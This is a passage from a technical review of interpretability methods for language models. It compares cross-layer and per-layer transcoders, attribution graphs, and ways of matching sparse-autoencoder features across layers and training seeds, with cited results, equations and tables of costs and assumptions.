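The CLT's main advantage over per-layer transcoders is shorter paths from the prompt to the output. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path length was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The replacement score measures the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output through features alone, without passing through an error term. On a prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, it was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. These figures come from single graphs chosen as illustrations, but averages over a set of ordinary text prompts also favoured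 the CLT.

The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" shows where the difference comes from. With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this path into layer 1 features that write to many later layers.

A plausible reason for such chains is that a model has to keep amplifying a feature to keep it readable, because the residual stream's norm grows from layer to layer and normalisation then shrinks everything in it. One cross-layer feature can do all the amplifying. It also makes the graph less fragile, since a single missing feature would break a chain of seven features.

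### Is the shorter graph the model's own?

However, the model may really work through those seven steps. The per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt also shows more than repetition, because Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the model itself does this, the CLT is unfaithful here.

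Their reply is to test the graphs by intervening on the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, completes "36+59=" with 95. The graph shows one pathway for the last digit and another for the rough size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, with the tens digit intact. (Suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, which is harder to explain.)

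Ameisen and colleagues also removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph predicted. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because, as they point out, the direct effect of one feature on another is nearly guaranteed to match the prediction when attention is frozen. The real test is whether the indirect effects also match.

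A harsher test is to make the same change to the original model and the local replacement model, then compare the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies compounded over later layers, with larger errors in the size of the effects than in their direction. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities, so they were not clearly more faithful on this test, despite their longer graphs.

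None of these tests compares the graph with a circuit known in advance. Lange and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, using a toy model whose weights they set by hand. The model computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. Its first MLP computes the two XORs and its second combines them. A CLT trained on this model reproduced both MLP outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, so the CLT represented a two-step circuit as two parallel one-step circuits. Per-layer transcoders did recover the second step.

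This happens because writing an active feature to one more layer adds almost nothing to the sparsity penalty, whereas activating a new feature at that layer adds up to $\lambda$. The difference that merges seven Copenhagen features into one therefore also favors skipping a real intermediate step. Adding up the decoder lengths layer by layer, as in the original crosscoder, would remove much of this difference but also weaken the pressure to merge true duplicates.

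A toy model with only 16 possible inputs makes a lookup table easier than real text does. Still, Lange and colleagues found a worrying case in Gemma 2 2B, which has memorised the MIT software licence. In the per-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs help to predict the word "sell". The CLT graph has no such features and looks like pure memorisation. Suppressing the verb features changed the model's prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence, so the model does seem to use them. But nobody knows the true circuit, or how often CLTs skip steps in real models.

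Newer evidence on where CLTs place their features is mixed. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base with 360 active features per token, which training could distribute freely across layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 of them, although its MLP output is easy to reconstruct, while the last layer received only 0.9. That fits the idea that early features help reconstruct the outputs of later layers. But the largest share went to layer 16, in the middle of the model, where reconstruction is hardest. If the CLT were collapsing most of the computation into its first layers, the middle layers shouldn't need so many features.

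### Attention is missing

A CLT graph shows what information attention moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give the example prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally". It omits the more interesting step, finding the word that followed "Aunt" before, because that step happens in the frozen attention pattern.

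The graph fails in the same way on multiple-choice questions. It traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the prompt but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the year the Second World War ended. Flow graphs don't show this either, because they compare features without regard to tokens.

In a 2025 review of the method, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode wrote that an extension accounting for attention had been proposed, but that nobody had reproduced it on open models. In 2026, Draye, Palit and colleagues still listed frozen attention as a limitation in *CLT-Forge*, which presents an open-source library for training CLTs.

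### Replications and public models

In the 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of transcoder more fairly. A CLT has many more decoder weights than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, so they gave both roughly the same number of parameters and trained them on GPT-2. CLTs still generally had higher replacement scores at a given sparsity, but the gap wasn't dramatic. The researchers also tried adding a linear connection to per-layer transcoders as a simple way to imitate cross-layer features. This improved reconstruction on GPT-2 but generally not the replacement score, so a lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a more complete graph.

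The main obstacle is still the compute needed for training. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, and that one with 5 million features for the 9B model would take about 3,844 hours. Draye and colleagues have since trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. They reported replacement scores of around 0.8 on this model and on GPT-2.

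Zhuo and colleagues have published the weights of their CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base. Distributing the feature budget over the layers during training, instead of giving every layer the same budget, raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617. Because the number of active features is fixed, they could skip most of the decoder arithmetic, which made each training step 2.9 times faster. The CLT leaves about 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

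Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, announced on 19 December 2025, is the broadest public collection. The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists partial crosscoders on the residual stream of every base Gemma 3 model, but CLTs only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Anyone who wants a CLT for a larger model has to train it, whereas the single-layer SAEs that Balagansky's methods need are already public.

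## When two features count as the same: matched weights, shared activity and repeated training

SAE Match and flow graphs link two features when their decoder directions agree. A crosscoder links them when they are active on the same tokens, even if their directions differ between layers. A third test is to remove each feature in turn and see whether the model's output changes in the same way. The results of these tests often agree but can differ.

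### Direction and activity can come apart

In November 2026, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, put direction and activity on comparable scales. If two features have decoder directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ of length 1 and activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a bar stands for the average over inputs, then

$$\text{direction} = d_1 \cdot d_2, \qquad \text{co-activation} = \frac{\overline{h_1 h_2}}{\sqrt{\overline{h_1^2} \times \overline{h_2^2}}}$$

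Co-activation is 0 for features that are never active together and 1 for features whose activations always rise and fall in proportion. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that either measure can be 1 while the other is 0, even when the SAE reconstructs the model's activations perfectly.

Tests of direction and tests of activity can disagree about whether two features are the same. Suppose the model stores temperature as a length along one direction, and the SAE has a "warm" feature for values up to 2 and a "hot" feature for values above 2. Both features write the same direction but are never active together, so a test of direction would count them as the same feature and a test of activity would not. Now suppose the model always writes two perpendicular directions at equal strength, and the SAE has one feature for each. These features are always active together, so a test of activity would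 merge them even though their directions differ.

The proof doesn't show that such pairs are common. Within one dictionary, training discourages the perpendicular pair, because a single feature pointing halfway between the two directions would do the same job with one active feature instead of two. Training doesn't discourage such pairs between separately trained dictionaries, and a concept whose direction changes across layers would produce one.

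A feature's effect on the output depends on both its direction and when it is active. If the rest of the model were linear, the similarity of two features' effects would equal their co-activation multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the later layers had transformed them. This similarity would be zero for two features that are never active together, however similar their directions are. Nearly parallel directions can also have opposite effects. For example, if $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, directions proportional to $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98. But if the later layers map $u$ to zero, only the $v$ components remain, and they have opposite signs.

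### Comparing directions across layers

The proof concerns two SAEs trained at the same place in the model. Comparing layers also requires assuming, as Laptev and colleagues state, that the two layers use their space in the same way, so that a direction has the same meaning at layer 11 as at layer 10.

Balagansky's methods compare feature directions from different layers as they stand, which assumes that a feature's direction changes little between layers. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) gives this assumption some support. It fitted affine maps (a matrix plus a constant) from one layer's activations to a later layer's in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B. The maps explained a large share of the variance in the later activations, though in Gemma the share fell as the layers grew farther apart. But a fitted matrix can rotate and stretch directions, so a good fit doesn't show that the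 directions stay the same. Passing each direction through the fitted map before comparing would relax the assumption, but fitting the map requires running some text through the model. *ReSAE* used half a million tokens for this.

The best defence of data-free matching is that cosine similarity tracked co-activation in practice. In Laptev and colleagues' predecessor experiment, features with a close match in the MLP output and a poor one in the previous residual stream tended to be active at the same time as the MLP match. They conclude that similarity in direction is a good proxy for correlated activity. That seems fair on average for neighbouring places in the model, but the result is much weaker support for any one match, because the groups' scores overlapped and many active features had no active predecessor.

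### Pointing the same way or switching each other on

Matching and tracing use similar arithmetic to answer different questions. For dictionaries at places $A$ and $B$, they compute

$$\text{matching: } W_{\text{dec}}^{(A)\top} W_{\text{dec}}^{(B)}, \qquad \text{tracing: } W_{\text{dec}}^{(A)\top} W_{\text{enc}}^{(B)\top}$$

The product of two features' decoder vectors gives a matching score, which measures whether the features point the same way. To measure whether an earlier feature would help to activate a later one, a tracing score uses the product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. For example, a transcoder feature might read the direction for "Polish surname" and write the direction for "Poland". An earlier feature that writes "Polish surname" would have a high tracing score with it but a matching score near zero, because the earlier feature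 is a cause of the later one but not the same feature.

The two scores should be closer in residual-stream SAEs. An SAE reconstructs its own input, so what a feature reads and what it writes tend to be similar.

Laptev and colleagues tested how well a matching can serve as a transcoder. They applied the set-up of SAE Match's layer-skipping test to layers 14 and 15, but tried several maps between the two dictionaries, which they compared by explained variance. Linking each feature to the partner with the highest cosine similarity worked best, and keeping the two largest products of folded decoder weights also beat the permutation.

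This is likely because the permutation can't match two features to the same partner. But the test covers only one pair of layers and, like the layer-skipping test, gives higher scores for copying what was already in the stream.

### Virtual weights and interference

Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight between two cross-layer transcoder features as the sum of their decoder-encoder products over all the layers that the source writes to before the target reads. Calculating it, like matching features by their weights, requires no data. A map of virtual weights could in principle describe the model on every prompt, whereas an attribution graph covers only one.

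In practice, the raw map is full of misleading connections. Features in superposition overlap, so a feature can have a large virtual weight to another on an unrelated subject. If the two are never active together, the weight never does anything, but nothing in the weights distinguishes it from a real connection. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference and correct for it with co-activation statistics:

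$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from source $i$ to target $j$, and $a$ is a feature's activation. The fraction is the source's average activation on tokens where the target is active, with more weight on tokens where the target is stronger. Suppose a source has a virtual weight of 0.5 to each of two targets. If this average is 2 for the first target, that connection gets a corrected weight of 1. If the source is never active with the second target, that connection gets a corrected weight of 0.

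For one feature that promotes the names of games, the correction kept the links to a similar feature and to one about Ultimate frisbee, and removed many links to unrelated features. It also turned some tiny virtual weights into strong connections, so the co-activation statistics do much more than filter out noise. The correction handles inhibition badly, presumably because a feature is seldom active at the same time as one it suppresses. For arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts, after which most of the connections made sense.

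Cosine matching is less exposed to interference because it uses only the best match. If 16,384 directions were spread at random through 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to any given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.09. Real directions cluster, so the true chance level is higher. A match of 0.8 is still unlikely to arise by chance, but a match of 0.3 is much harder to judge.

### What a missing match means

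A feature may lack a match because the model changed it, or because the next dictionary happened to divide the space differently. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated the second cause. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if encoder and decoder matching both gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

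Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were shared for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the features appeared in only one. Some of these were interpretable, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

If a layer did nothing, so that its output equaled its input, and two SAEs were trained before and after it from different seeds, more than half of their features could still be unmatched by Paulo and Belrose's standard. A count of unmatched features across layers therefore means little without a baseline from repeated training at one layer.

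Balagansky has since co-written a study that provides such baselines, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream. For each feature, they measured how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% did. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because they also required the encoder to match. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

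Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of the other SAEs. With 16,384 features, the unstable share varied by model and layer:

| Model | Earlier layer | Middle layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 21.9% (layer 4) | 8.0% (layer 7) | 3.1% (layer 10) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.2% (layer 7) | 1.3% (layer 12) | 0.5% (layer 18) |

The Gemma figures are encouraging for SAE Match because few features at these layers depend entirely on the seed. Unstable features are therefore unlikely to explain why SAE Match found almost no "same" pairs just before layer 10. The comparison is rough, however, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different type of SAE from Gemma Scope's.

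The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they filled much the same region of the space in every run. An experiment reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly each time, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Each run seems to cover the plane with a different set of directions. An unmatched feature in a real model may therefore still be present in the next dictionary, spread over several features that cover the same region. The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't establish that it explains every unstable feature.

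### The seed behind Gemma Scope

Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so they think Balagansky and colleagues' positive results with SAE Match probably depend on this choice. The shared seed also weakens the argument that feature numbers are arbitrary across layers, because feature 500 may have started from the same direction in every residual-stream SAE of the same size.

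In the flow graph for particle physics, the shared seed didn't keep the concept at the same feature number across layers. The graph's 26 residual-stream features, one per layer, all have different numbers. A shared seed could still make neighbouring dictionaries divide up the space in similar ways, which would make matching look easier than it is.

Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that using the same seed for every layer has a limited effect on matching. On GPT-2, stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer. Stable features appear regardless of the seed, so a shared seed isn't needed to explain their matches. Repeating SAE Match on Gemma 2 2B with a different seed for each layer would test this directly.

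When a single feature has no match in the later layer, one could retrain that layer's SAE several times. If the feature never turns up, the model has probably changed it, but if it turns up in most runs, the original dictionary just missed it. Retraining requires data, though, and avoiding that is the main attraction of data-free matching. It may not be worthwhile for unstable features, since masking four times as many of them harmed GPT-2's predictions less than masking stable ones did.

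### Different widths, different models and partial matches

Dictionary width matters too. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths and concluded that there is no canonical set of features, since a feature in a small dictionary can become several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Song and colleagues argue that consistency between training runs should be a main standard for judging SAEs. Lan and colleagues looked for similarity between different language models by comparing whole feature spaces, which is a looser standard than finding a match for each feature.

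Suvorikova and colleagues allow partial matches by dividing each feature's activity among its counterparts in the other dictionary. This shows differences that a yes-or-no match would hide. For example, in two SAEs trained on a tiny story-writing model, a pair of features both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 98.75% of one feature's activity to the other, but this made up only 55% of the other's total.

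The strictest comparison is of the features' effects on the model's output. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) matched features between SAEs trained from different seeds on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed each feature and, separately, its match, then compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary width, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

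Li could predict most of these results without running the later layers, from how differently the two features contribute at their own layer:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the similarity of the activations and $r$ is the ratio of their overall sizes. Predicting a pass whenever the error was at most 0.25 was wrong for no more than 1.3% of pairs in any setting, although Li added this rule after seeing the main results.

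The usual cutoff for direction, a cosine of 0.7, is much more lenient than Li's rule. If two features have that cosine and identical activations, the error is $1 + 1 - 1.4 = 0.6$, well above Li's limit of 0.25. Two features can therefore count as shared in a seed study and still fail Li's rule. It is unknown whether the pass rates would be similar in language models.

### Matching by activity instead

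*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells et al., 2024) had already linked features in neighbouring layers by correlating their activations. This method tests co-activation directly, but collecting the statistics takes a lot of text.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, built a more elaborate version and tested it against Balagansky's methods. For each feature, they find the tokens on which it is most active. To compare features from two layers, they take the model's states at a single layer for both sets of tokens and calculate how far one set of states would have to move to become the other. Because all the states come from one layer, the directions in the two dictionaries don't need to be aligned.

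A language model then judged whether matched features had similar descriptions. The table gives the share of 100 pairs that it rated "similar":

| Layers matched | Cao and colleagues | Flow-graph matching | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% | 6.6% |

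The large gap on Gemma is weaker evidence against Balagansky's methods than its size suggests, because the Gemma SAEs were trained on MLP outputs. Each MLP output is a separate addition to the residual stream, so there is little reason to expect its features to keep their directions from one layer to the next. The GPT-2 SAEs were trained on the residual stream itself, where SAE Match is meant to work, and there flow-graph matching did almost as well as the new method between neighbouring layers.

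The judging also favours Cao and colleagues' method, because the descriptions came from the tokens on which features were active, which the method also uses. High description scores can also be misleading. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could still get high scores, though few of their features reappeared across seeds. When Cao and colleagues replaced features with their matches and measured the model's loss, the three methods were nearly tied between neighbouring layers in both models.

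The GPT-2 results confirm that chaining matches is risky. Between layers 5 and 11, chaining through every layer in between lowered flow-graph matching from 20.0% to 7.8% and SAE Match from 22.2% to 6.8%.

### Assumptions and costs

The table assumes that public single-layer SAEs already exist for the model.

| Method | Data needed for linking | Further training | Held fixed across layers | Main things missed |
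|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Match | None | None | Decoder direction, with one partner per feature | Features that split, merge or turn |
| Flow graphs | None | None for the residual stream and MLPs; new attention SAEs for Gemma | Decoder direction | Causes at other tokens; features that turn sharply |
| Activation matching | Text run through the model | None | The tokens on which a feature is active | Different features that respond to the same tokens |
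| Crosscoder | Activations from all layers | As much as one equally wide SAE per layer | One activation per feature | The layer at which a feature switches on |
| Cross-layer transcoder with attribution graphs | Activations from all layers, then each prompt studied | About 210 H100-hours for 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B (estimate) | One activation per feature, read at one layer | Why attention moves information; possibly intermediate steps |
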